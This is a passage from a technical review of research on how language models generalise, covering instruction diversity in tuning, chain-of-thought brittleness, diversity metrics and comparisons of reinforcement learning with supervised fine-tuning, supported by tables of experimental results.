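The formula for g also shows that training on a broader range of tasks can increase error. Suppose inputs have two numbers, there is no noise, and the best linear-attention model trains either on tasks along the first direction only or on tasks along each direction equally often. The table gives its average squared error on test tasks of length 1.

| Training tasks | Examples per prompt | Error along the first direction | Error along the second |
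|---|---|---|---|
| First direction only | 10 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Both directions | 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| First direction only | 100 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Both directions | 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If every test task lies along the first direction, broader training raises the error from 0.17 to 0.23 with ten examples in the prompt. The model keeps its estimate of the second component, which is only noise on these tasks, and gives less weight to its estimate of the first. Longer prompts nearly eliminate this increase in error. If the test tasks might lie along the second direction, broader training is much better at either prompt length.

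Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of linear attention for any pair of training and test distributions, with limited numbers of prompts, examples and tasks. One part of the error depends on how well the two distributions match. If they vary along the same d axes, this part is

(1/d) Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub>

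where c<sub>i</sub> is the variance of the test tasks along axis i, and k<sub>i</sub> is a penalty set by training. The penalty is largest along the axes where the training tasks vary least. The researchers proved this for large numbers of training prompts and conjecture that it always holds.

One calculation of the error, in 120 dimensions, used training tasks that varied a lot along some axes and hardly at all along others. Adding more training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks came from the same distribution. But it could raise the error when the test tasks lay along an axis that training had neglected, even though the training set became more diverse. This is probably because more tasks lead the model to keep its estimates along more axes, which adds noise, while it still learns almost nothing about the neglected one.

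A model can sometimes perform better when its training tasks are distributed differently from its test tasks. In one example, the variance of the test tasks fell gradually from the first axis to the last. When there were few training tasks relative to the dimension, the model did better if those tasks were more concentrated on the leading axes than the test tasks were, because it learned a few directions well instead of many badly. Too much concentration raised the error again, and the advantage faded as the number of training tasks grew.

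Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer and tested it on a range of task distributions. The matching term ranked these distributions by difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.99. But a cruder measure, which compares only the training and testing variances and ignores the number of tasks and the length of the prompts, reached 0.96.

### Chain-of-thought reasoning on unfamiliar problems

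Language models often use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how far this ability extends beyond the training data. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations, R and S, to strings of letters. R replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. S moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

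The researchers compared four levels of novelty. In the table, RS means R followed by S, and a response counts as correct only if both the intermediate step and the answer are right.

| Grade of novelty | Example of training pairs | Example of a test pair | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs as in training | RS | RS | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | RS, SR, SS | RR | 0.01% |
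| One familiar and one new operation | RR | RS | 0% |
| Only new operations | SS | RR | 0% |

The second row is the most informative because training included R both as a first step and as a second step. When tested on RR, the model wrote the correct intermediate string every time but then almost always gave the wrong answer. In training, R as a first step was always followed by S, and the model copied this pattern by applying S instead of the second R. The 0.01% of answers that were correct seem to be coincidences, because R and S give the same result on 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%), such as ANAN.

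Models trained only on RS and tested on SR had the opposite problem, getting every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The order of R and S doesn't affect the result, so a model could write out the steps for RS and still get the right answer. When Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, the models no longer got the answers right.

Unfamiliar lengths were just as difficult. Models trained only on four-letter strings never solved a problem with two, three, five or six letters, and they tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. They did better when the training text was arranged to expose them to a range of lengths. Noise in the prompt also caused errors, especially when it affected the string or the names of the operations.

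Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that the test loss is at most the training loss plus 2BΔ and a small sampling term. Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far apart the training and test distributions are. But if no test case could occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so any result satisfies it, including a perfect one. In the example of the two lines and the plane, Δ is 1 and the model still makes no avoidable errors.

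Goedecke replied in a blog post, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, that the model, with only about 600,000 weights, was too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He adds that the task is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one that isn't working. He also points out that people reason badly outside their own fields, and that the study doesn't compare the model with them.

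A revised version of the study partly answers the first objection. It includes models with up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, which failed in similar ways. The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On new pairs of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen scored 0.01%. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both solved all problems of that length but almost none with one step or three. These results make model size an unlikely explanation. They show what a pretrained model learns from narrow fine-tuning, but not how far the reasoning it learned from varied text extends.

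The lack of variety in the training data seems to limit the models more than their size does. Two operations give only four pairs to learn from, and no training example contradicted the shortcut "after R, apply S". Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models, which trained on far more combinations, solved nearly all the new ones. The failure was also easy to repair, since the models quickly learned to handle the new operations when examples of them made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues see this as further evidence that models depend on their training distribution, but it also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to handle the new operations.

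### Which kinds of extrapolation have support

Goddard and colleagues compare their results with studies of other changes between training and testing. In work by Hill and colleagues, transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks, as the subspace theorem would predict. In experiments by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, transformers failed when the inputs changed but the tasks stayed the same. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs were not varied enough. More varied inputs helped in their own test, though the results were noisy. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that transformers mostly failed when the type of relation between inputs and outputs changed, even after training on varied tasks.

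| What is new in the test | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|
| A mixture of directions that training used one at a time | Yes, in theory for linear attention and in small transformers |
| A direction far from the training region | Only if the region was wide, about 120° or more in noiseless regression |
| A shorter task vector in a familiar direction | Yes, after training on caps of about 45° or more |
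| A direction at right angles to every training task | No |
| Inputs from a different distribution | Mostly no, but varied training inputs may help |
| A new type of relation between input and output | Mostly no |
| A new length, after training on only one | No |

These failures need different remedies. A model trained only on four-letter strings has no examples from which to learn that length can vary, and training on several lengths may correct this. If no training task uses a certain direction, more tasks of the same kind cannot help, and the developer has to add tasks that use it.

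Outsiders often cannot tell which row of the table applies to a commercial language model. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, developers of these models do not disclose the training data, so outsiders cannot measure how far a prompt lies from it.

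## What matters more in instruction tuning, more instructions or more examples of each?

Developers who want 100,000 examples for instruction tuning could collect 100 examples for each of 1,000 instructions, or 1,000 examples for each of 100. In controlled experiments, the first option works better, at least until the model has trained on enough different instructions. The experiments also show that thousands of instructions of one type can be less useful than a mixture of several types.

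### Early results with real instructions

FLAN (2021) was one of the first large tests of instruction tuning. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), it combined 62 datasets, with up to 30,000 examples from each. The researchers kept one type of task out of training and then tested the model on it. Instruction tuning improved performance on that type in models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but made it worse in models with 8 billion or fewer. The FLAN paper suggests that the small models had used up their capacity on the training tasks. In the regression experiments, however, extra capacity raised the number of tasks that a small transformer needed to generalize. Pretraining may explain the difference, since a larger language model has already learned more that it can apply to a new task.

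The FLAN researchers also varied the number of task types, or clusters, in the training data, and found that training on more clusters improved results on the clusters left out. In experiments with Super-NaturalInstructions, a larger collection from 2022, adding new tasks kept helping after adding examples of each task had stopped. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) lists both among the studies that established the value of diverse instructions. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) adds that very many examples per task may cause overfitting.

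LIMA (2023) used only 1,000 selected examples, and *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* cites it among studies in which small, high-quality datasets outperformed larger ones. These results seem to favour quality over both diversity and volume. However, none of these studies could change the number of tasks alone, because a new task in a real dataset also brings new subjects, different authors and perhaps a different level of difficulty.

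### One million string rewrites

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided this problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* by using an artificial task. Each instruction has the form x → y, and the model has to replace the first x in a string of letters with y. Given "an → ot" and "banana", it should output "botana". The general rule is to do this for any x and y, but a model could instead memorise the replacements it saw in training.

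The researchers trained small, six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch. Every training set had one million examples, but the number of different instructions varied. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with new instructions.

| Instructions in training | Examples of each | Result on new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | More than 3,300 | Always failed |
| About 400 | About 2,500 | Accuracy rose sharply |
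| 1,000 | 1,000 | Succeeded |
| 100,000 | 10 | Succeeded |

There are about 456,000 possible instructions for replacing one pair of letters with another, and far more for longer strings, so the models generalised from a tiny share of them. The exact threshold is a little uncertain because Zhang and colleagues give it as 400 in some places and 500 in others.

Because the experiment kept the total number of examples fixed, it directly answers the developer's question, but it doesn't show whether 200 instructions would be enough with a hundred million examples. The regression results suggest they wouldn't be, since extra data below the threshold moved those models away from the general solution.

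In a second version, some inputs did not contain x, and the model had to return them unchanged. Models trained on few instructions returned every input unchanged, including those that needed a replacement. If half the test inputs need no change, such a model scores 50% without following any new instruction. The researchers therefore scored the two kinds of input separately. On inputs that needed a replacement, models again generalised only when trained on more than about 400 instructions.

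The inputs matter as well as the instructions. Zhang, Wang and Charton varied how often x appeared in each training input, as described in their longer account of the experiments, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024). The test inputs contained x between 1 and 20 times.

| Occurrences of x in training inputs | 200 instructions | 500 instructions | 1,000 instructions | 2,000 instructions |
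|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Varied inputs reduced the number of instructions the models needed, but could not make up for having only 200.

### Instructions of a single type

Real instruction sets often contain many instructions of a few types. To imitate this, the researchers restricted both x and y to strings with a regular structure.

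| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated letters | aaabbbccc |
| Repeated pattern | abcabc |
| Mirrored pattern | abccbaabc |

Models were trained on strings with three to six repeats, then tested on strings with fewer. Models trained on one type of string could follow new instructions with the same structure, but their accuracy on strings with fewer repeats was zero. Training on repeated letters and repeated patterns together did not help. Models trained on all three types did generalise to fewer repeats and to strings without any such structure, but they still needed enough instructions. Training with 500 instructions failed, while training with 5,000 gave high accuracy.

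A model trained only on repeated letters can read one letter from each group and ignore the rest, so it never has to learn to copy an arbitrary string. Mixing types makes such shortcuts less useful, but then two types should have helped somewhat, and it is not clear why the third made so much difference. The result resembles that of the experiment with regression tasks drawn from a cap of the sphere, where the model succeeded on distant tasks only when the cap was wide enough and there were enough tasks.

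### When a few instructions dominate

In most real datasets, some instructions are much more common than others. Zhang and colleagues distributed a million examples unevenly among 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 instructions. The unevenness made little difference with 10,000 or more instructions, but with 1,000, accuracy dropped steeply once the distribution became too uneven.

Their explanation is that an instruction has little effect on a model if it makes up less than 0.1% of the data, so a model with 1,000 uneven instructions effectively trains on fewer than the 500 or so it needs. But 0.1% of a million examples is still 1,000. In an even set of 100,000 instructions, each makes up only 0.001%, and models trained on such sets did well. The cause is therefore more likely to be that the common instructions dominate than that the others are rare.

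The effective number of instructions expresses this dominance:

N<sub>eff</sub> = exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the data that uses instruction i. The sum with its minus sign is the entropy of the distribution. If all instructions are equally common, N<sub>eff</sub> is simply their number. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 instructions account for 90% of the examples, and the other 900 share the rest equally. Then N<sub>eff</sub> is about 172, which is below the threshold. With 10,000 instructions in the same proportions, it is about 1,720, which is above it. This would explain why only the smallest set suffered.

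### A cipher for Llama 2

Pretrained language models can already replace one string with another, so the researchers gave Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by moving each letter forward in the alphabet by a given number of places. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and move each letter 3 places, "The cat slept" becomes "The grj slept".

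The training set had 40,000 sequences, and the test instructions used words from a separate dictionary. With few instructions in training, the fine-tuned model was right only when the sentence needed no change. It learned to replace and encrypt the word when the training set included more instructions.

To vary the volume of data separately, Zhang and colleagues discarded half of the examples from a training set with 9,000 instructions. Removing examples evenly across instructions did not hurt performance, but removing them unevenly did.

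### Algebra with unfamiliar identities

Later that year, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-If*, moved from letters to algebra. Here the instruction is an identity, such as

a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b)

and the model has to find the part of a longer expression that fits the left side and rewrite it. In (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², for example, a is 2x + 5 and b is 3y − 6. The model must recognise the pattern although neither letter appears in the expression.

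Mistral-7B models fine-tuned on 50,000 examples did better on new identities when those examples covered more identities, even though the models saw fewer examples of each.

A second experiment tested whether specialists, models that only need to do one type of task well, benefit from training on other tasks. The researchers chose a set of core identities and tested the model only on those, but with more deeply nested expressions than in training. They then replaced some of the core training examples with examples of other identities. Accuracy first rose and then fell as the share of other identities increased. It also rose when the other examples covered more identities.

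### How much general data a coding model needs

Code generation gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two coding models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeQwen-7B, on 20,000 examples. They replaced some coding examples with instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of varied everyday requests. Each score is an average over two coding benchmarks and their stricter versions.

| General instructions among 20,000 examples | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeQwen |
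|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 (5%) | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 (10%) | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 (15%) | 66.2 | not tested |
| 4,000 (20%) | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 (25%) | 64.5 | not tested |

Both models did best when general instructions made up 10% of the training mixture. With that mixture, DeepSeek-Coder also beat a version trained on 75,000 coding examples, which scored 66.4.

These gains are small. HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, has 164 problems, and a model trained on the 10% mixture solved ten more of them than one trained on the coding data alone. The whole pattern is less likely to be due to chance, because both models peaked at the same mixture. But 10% is not the best proportion in every case. With 75,000 training examples in total, DeepSeek-Coder scored between 67.2 and 68.1 when anywhere from 1,000 to 15,000 of them came from Alpaca. The best score, 68.4, came from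 a set with only 3% general data, half of it Alpaca and half worked reasoning.

"Diversity" also means something different in the coding experiments. The string experiments varied the number of distinct instructions. The coding data already contained thousands of different problems, and Alpaca added other types of instruction, so the coding results support wider coverage rather than a larger number of instructions.

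### A general model and the test it improves on

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B as a general-purpose model. They started with UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and replaced part of it with more varied instructions from OpenOrca. They tested coding, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and used IFEval to check whether responses obeyed precise instructions.

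| Training data | Average score | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| 40,000 UltraInteract | 41.0 | 50.3 |
| 30,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 47.6 | 51.6 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 46.1 | 51.9 |

They conclude that diversity matters more than quantity for generalist models. The averages that include IFEval support this, because training on 20,000 mixed examples gives a higher score than training on 80,000 from UltraInteract alone. Without IFEval, the 80,000 UltraInteract examples give the higher average, by 2.6 points. Mixing still helps somewhat on the other tests, where 40,000 mixed examples match 80,000 from UltraInteract, but the advantage almost disappears when both sets have 80,000. Most of the benefit is on IFEval, the test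 UltraInteract had prepared the model for least.

### Measuring the diversity of real instructions

Distinct instructions are harder to count than pairs of strings, because "summarise this letter" and "give me the gist of this email" differ in wording but ask for almost the same thing. Rewording an instruction does not add a new task, although *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that training on varied wordings helps a model handle wordings it has not seen.

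One solution is to count instruction templates, which have blanks in place of specific details. *FineInstructions* (2026) reports 4.3 million templates among about a billion instructions generated from web documents. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions. The number of templates grows as the number of documents to the power of 0.24, so ten times as many documents yield about 1.7 times as many templates. This slow growth may be partly due to the method, which takes its templates from a fixed library of 18 million.

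Other measures use distances between embeddings, with results that depend on which distances they include. Suppose four instructions lie on a line.

| Positions | Sum of all distances | Average distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 3.33 | 0.33 |

The first set consists of two instructions and their duplicates, yet it scores as more diverse under the sum than the second set, which has four different instructions. Using the distance to the nearest neighbour corrects this, but duplicated instructions then contribute nothing to the score.

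To calculate an entropy measure, researchers group the instructions into clusters of similar meaning, then apply the formula for N<sub>eff</sub>, or its logarithm, to the clusters' shares of the dataset. The result shows when a dataset consists mostly of one type of instruction, but not how much the instructions within a cluster differ.

### Do these measures predict performance?

*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* tests such measures on 53 instruction sets for Llama 3 8B and 25 for Qwen 2.5 7B, each containing 10,000 examples. The table gives the measures' average correlation with the performance of the fine-tuned models.

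| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| How well the set represents the full pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Entropy over clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The same study proposes a measure called NovelSum, which adds up the distances from each example to all the others. It gives near neighbours more weight and stretches distances in crowded regions, where small differences in meaning can matter more. Its high correlation depends on these choices. Without the extra weight for near neighbours, the correlation on Llama fell from 0.97 to 0.55.

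The high correlations do not show that diversity caused the differences in performance. Some of the sets came from different sources, such as internet users and a company's employees, which can differ in the quality of their responses as well as in diversity. A few sets also consisted of many copies of only 100 distinct examples, and such extreme cases can raise a correlation. The two benchmarks test conversation, so the study does not show how the models would do on unfamiliar types of task.

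Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, controlled the data more strictly. One language model generated all the training examples, 1.5 million for mathematics and 1.5 million for judging whether one statement follows from another. The researchers drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes and varying diversity from these pools and trained a model on each. They tested the models on seven benchmarks per task that differed from the data the examples were based on.

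Their own measure, G-Vendi, compares what training examples would do to a model. For each example, a small language model supplies the gradient, which describes how its weights would change to make the correct response more probable. Jung and colleagues scale all the gradients to the same length and compress each into 1,024 numbers. Then

G-Vendi = exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>)

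where λ<sub>i</sub> is the share of the gradients' total variation along direction i. This is the formula for N<sub>eff</sub> again, with directions in place of instructions. If every example changes the weights in the same direction, the score is 1. If the changes are spread evenly over 50 directions at right angles, the score is 50.

| Measure | Rank correlation, mathematics | Rank correlation, inference |
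|---|---|---|
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |

On the new benchmarks, training on 10,000 diverse examples often worked better than training on 100,000 less diverse ones. On test problems from the same source as the training data, the number of examples mattered more than their diversity. These results would be expected if extra examples mainly improve performance on familiar cases and diversity mainly improves it on unfamiliar ones.

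To find out what kind of diversity G-Vendi detects, Jung and colleagues generated two datasets, one from 10,000 problems and 100 descriptions of people to write for, the other from 100 problems and 10,000 descriptions. The second was more diverse when measured by embeddings, presumably because its topics and wording varied more. But models trained on 50,000 examples from the first reached 63% of the reference model's performance, compared with 42% for the second, which matches G-Vendi's ranking. In mathematics, varying the solution methods matters much more than varying names and settings.

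The test problems were new, but they required mathematics or inference, which the models had been trained on. FLAN's test was harder in this respect, because the training data excluded the whole type of task being tested.

### Quality, difficulty and overlap with the test

A model trained on a more diverse dataset may do better because the dataset also has better responses, harder problems or more examples that resemble the test. The string experiments rule out most of these explanations, since a program generated every instruction and every correct answer. With real instructions, researchers can usually control for only some of them.

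In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed quality by replacing the original responses to 117,000 instructions with new ones from a single model. They then built training sets of fixed size that contained few or many topics, tags describing parts of an instruction, or medium-frequency words. A language model compared the responses of the fine-tuned models with those of a model trained on a random set. The table shows how much the resulting score changed between the least and most diverse sets, according to a fitted line.

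| What varied | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of the instructions | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Tags of the instructions | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Words in the instructions | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| Words in the responses | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Diversity of topics and tags therefore still helped when the responses were of similar quality, but it helped less in the larger sets. A wider vocabulary in the instructions was harmful. The large gain from varied words in the responses is harder to interpret, because sets with more distinct words may also have longer responses, which a language model acting as judge may prefer.

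Quality also matters on its own. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a method that selects examples by how well they work as demonstrations in a prompt. Training on the selected examples beat training on the full dataset even without the method's steps for increasing diversity, but worked best with them. Performance peaked at 15% of the data and declined slightly beyond that.

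Difficulty is less well studied. Jung and colleagues measured average perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model and may be a rough sign of difficulty. It correlated negatively with performance in mathematics (−0.63) and positively in inference (0.60), whereas G-Vendi correlated positively in both. Harder examples therefore seem unlikely to explain G-Vendi's success, though perplexity also reflects unusual wording. In the generalist experiment, the more diverse data replaced complex reasoning problems, so greater difficulty doesn't obviously explain that result either.

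Overlap with the test is the most serious of these objections, because some measures of diversity include it by design. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into separate features. They first collect example data from the target task and identify the relevant features that these data activate. Feature activation coverage is then

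FAC = (relevant features active in both the training data and the target data) / (relevant features active in the target data)

If the target data activate 200 relevant features and the training data activate 150 of them, FAC is 75%. FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with performance. Generating examples for the missing features allowed 2,000 examples to match a dataset of 300,000 on a test of instruction following.

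This is strong evidence for coverage, but not for diversity in general. Ten thousand instructions on unrelated tasks might activate none of the 50 missing features and leave FAC at 75%. The method also requires the developer to know the target task in advance, so it can show which examples to add for that task but gives no guarantee for requests that nobody anticipated.

### When 500 problems are enough

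In one recent experiment, diversity made almost no difference. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on another model's long, step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, a form of distillation. They generated 64,000 solutions for each of two training sets, with 128 solutions to each of 500 problems in one and 4 to each of 16,000 in the other, and kept the correct ones. Average accuracy across four models and five mathematical benchmarks was nearly the same with either set.

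These results suggest that the models already had most of the knowledge they needed and mainly learned how to organise long reasoning. Two other results support this. Models trained only on solutions with wrong final answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones, and models also improved after training on problems they could already solve.

If this is right, the 16,000 problems all teach much the same behaviour, so the data effectively contain one instruction with many examples. The result would then be consistent with the string experiments, where the model had to learn a procedure it did not yet have. It is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Jung and colleagues, in which models trained on data based on only 100 problems did badly. However, Yu and colleagues chose their 500 problems at random from the full set, so the sample probably included most of the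 common solution methods. They varied the number of problems only for mathematics and tested those models only on mathematics, so 500 may still be too few for a model that has to follow unfamiliar types of instruction.

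## Do reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning need different amounts of variety?

Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning (RL) produces more general abilities than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from equally narrow data. This belief comes largely from a January 2025 paper, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", whose title became a slogan, but later experiments have traced much of the difference to the data each method received. During RL, a model generates varied solutions as it trains, whereas SFT uses only the solutions in its dataset. But RL doesn't generate new instructions or environments, and it seems to need variety in those too.

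### One rule for the face cards

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards, each used once, into an expression that equals 24. The prompt stated the face cards' values. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It chose its moves from compass directions such as "northeast" in training and from relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test.

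The researchers first trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters using SFT, then continued with either SFT or RL, using the same compute for each. The table gives performance under the unseen rule. For navigation, performance is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
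| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL also did better when the rules stayed the same but the images changed. Training with RL on routes in New York raised success on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

Most of the gap in the table comes from ability that SFT destroyed. In text navigation, SFT lowered the score by 79.5 points, while RL raised it by 11. The starting model could already use the relative directions, so a method that only preserved this ability would have done well.

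RL also had help from a verifier, a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. RL gained about 6 points on the unseen card rule with ten rounds of checking, but only about half a point with one. Without the initial SFT, RL failed completely on the card game because the model's responses were too disorganised to score. RL also failed to restore performance on the unseen rule when it started from a model that had been given too much SFT.

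### How a fixed instruction becomes irrelevant

Both methods trained the model on a single rule, so no training example required it to read the rule. Suppose the cards are K, 8, 4 and 2.

| Rule in the prompt | A correct answer | Answer if the model always takes K as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| K counts as 10 (training) | 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 | 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 |
| K counts as 5 | 5 × 4 + 8 ÷ 2 | 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 |
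| K counts as 13 | 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 | 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 |

If every training prompt says that K counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still get every example right. More hands of cards under the same rule would not change this.

RL has the same weakness, since a model that ignores the sentence still gets full reward in training. The two methods probably differ because SFT trains the model to copy the demonstrations, even when it would have written something else, while RL strengthens attempts that the model already makes. If those attempts use the rule in the prompt, RL does not discourage the model from using it.

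In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and colleagues tested whether SFT models really ignore a fixed instruction. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. The test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

After SFT on the correct moves, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 0% on all three sets of new names. It scored 93% on a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt specified the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it used the old names even when the prompt specified new ones.

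To correct this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four names with random words in each training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. Answering with the old names was now wrong in every example. The model scored between 84% and 92% on the unseen names and 0% on the fake test. In the card game, they varied the face cards' values during training, and a Llama model's score rose from 0% to 64% on the test where all face cards counted as 5.

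The paper concludes that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. But on Chu and colleagues' own card test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts alone brought the two models to only 6% and 7%. No card in training was worth more than 10, so the test required unfamiliar arithmetic as well as an unfamiliar rule.

### What worked reasoning adds

Lin and colleagues also trained on demonstrations that included the reasoning before each answer. The table shows the results for Qwen. Each Sokoban score is an average over three tests. The harder puzzles had a larger grid, a second box, or both.

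| Training | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, harder puzzles | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 39% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 88% | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning | 58% | 46% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 98% | 57% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 67% | 27% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, because they added variety only to the instructions. Reasoning helped with both harder puzzles and changed instructions. In the card game, it removed most of the errors under a new rule even when the training prompts were fixed, perhaps because a model that writes out the value of each card has to look it up in the prompt. But in Sokoban, reasoning without varied prompts reached only 22% when the new names were a mixture of symbols, digits and letters.

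The last two rows do not settle which method is better. The reasoning used for SFT came from another model that the researchers had trained with RL on these tasks, so SFT was partly training on RL's output. It is unclear from the paper whether the RL runs also had varied prompts. For each method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest average score on these same tests, excluding the fake ones. The Llama model also did better with RL on the five-card problems, solving 37% of them, compared with 23% after SFT with both improvements.

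### Scores that fall before they recover

Other studies had found that SFT on mathematics did little to improve coding or science and could weaken instruction following. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced this result with one pass through the data, then trained for longer. Their main dataset had 20,480 mathematical problems with long solutions written by a larger model. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights over eight passes.

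| Training steps | Passes | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions | Length of coding answers, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 765 |
| 20 | ¼ | 68.2% | 14.8% | 36.1% | 14,600 |
| 80 | 1 | 91.3% | 43.3% | 59.6% | 18,200 |
| 160 | 2 | 93.7% | 48.3% | 63.5% | 15,700 |
| 640 | 8 | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 12,500 |

After one pass through the mathematics data, the model was worse at following instructions, but after eight passes it was better than before training. Testing it only after the first pass would have missed this improvement. Ren and colleagues link the early decline to the length of the answers. The model quickly learns to write long answers, but at first it keeps exploring unproductive approaches.

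Longer training can also reduce accuracy. With a high learning rate that never decreased, coding accuracy reached 51.3% after four passes over the data and fell to 38.0% after ten.

The researchers also compared repetition with variety by training one model on 2,500 examples eight times and another on 20,000 examples once, with the same number of steps and examples per step. The smaller set gave better results in coding (51.7% against 45.4%) and in following instructions (63.4% against 59.8%). These results seem to conflict with the string-rewriting experiments, where more instructions with fewer examples of each worked better, but the reason may be that a single pass is too little to learn from such long solutions. When both sets got eight passes, the larger one did better, reaching 55.1% in coding, though it also used eight times as much compute.

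### The solutions matter more than the range of problems

Ren and colleagues then changed the training solutions. The first three datasets in the table contain the same kind of mathematical problem, and the last contains only Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data for the 14-billion-weight model | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions |
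|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Varied problems, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Varied problems, final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Varied problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

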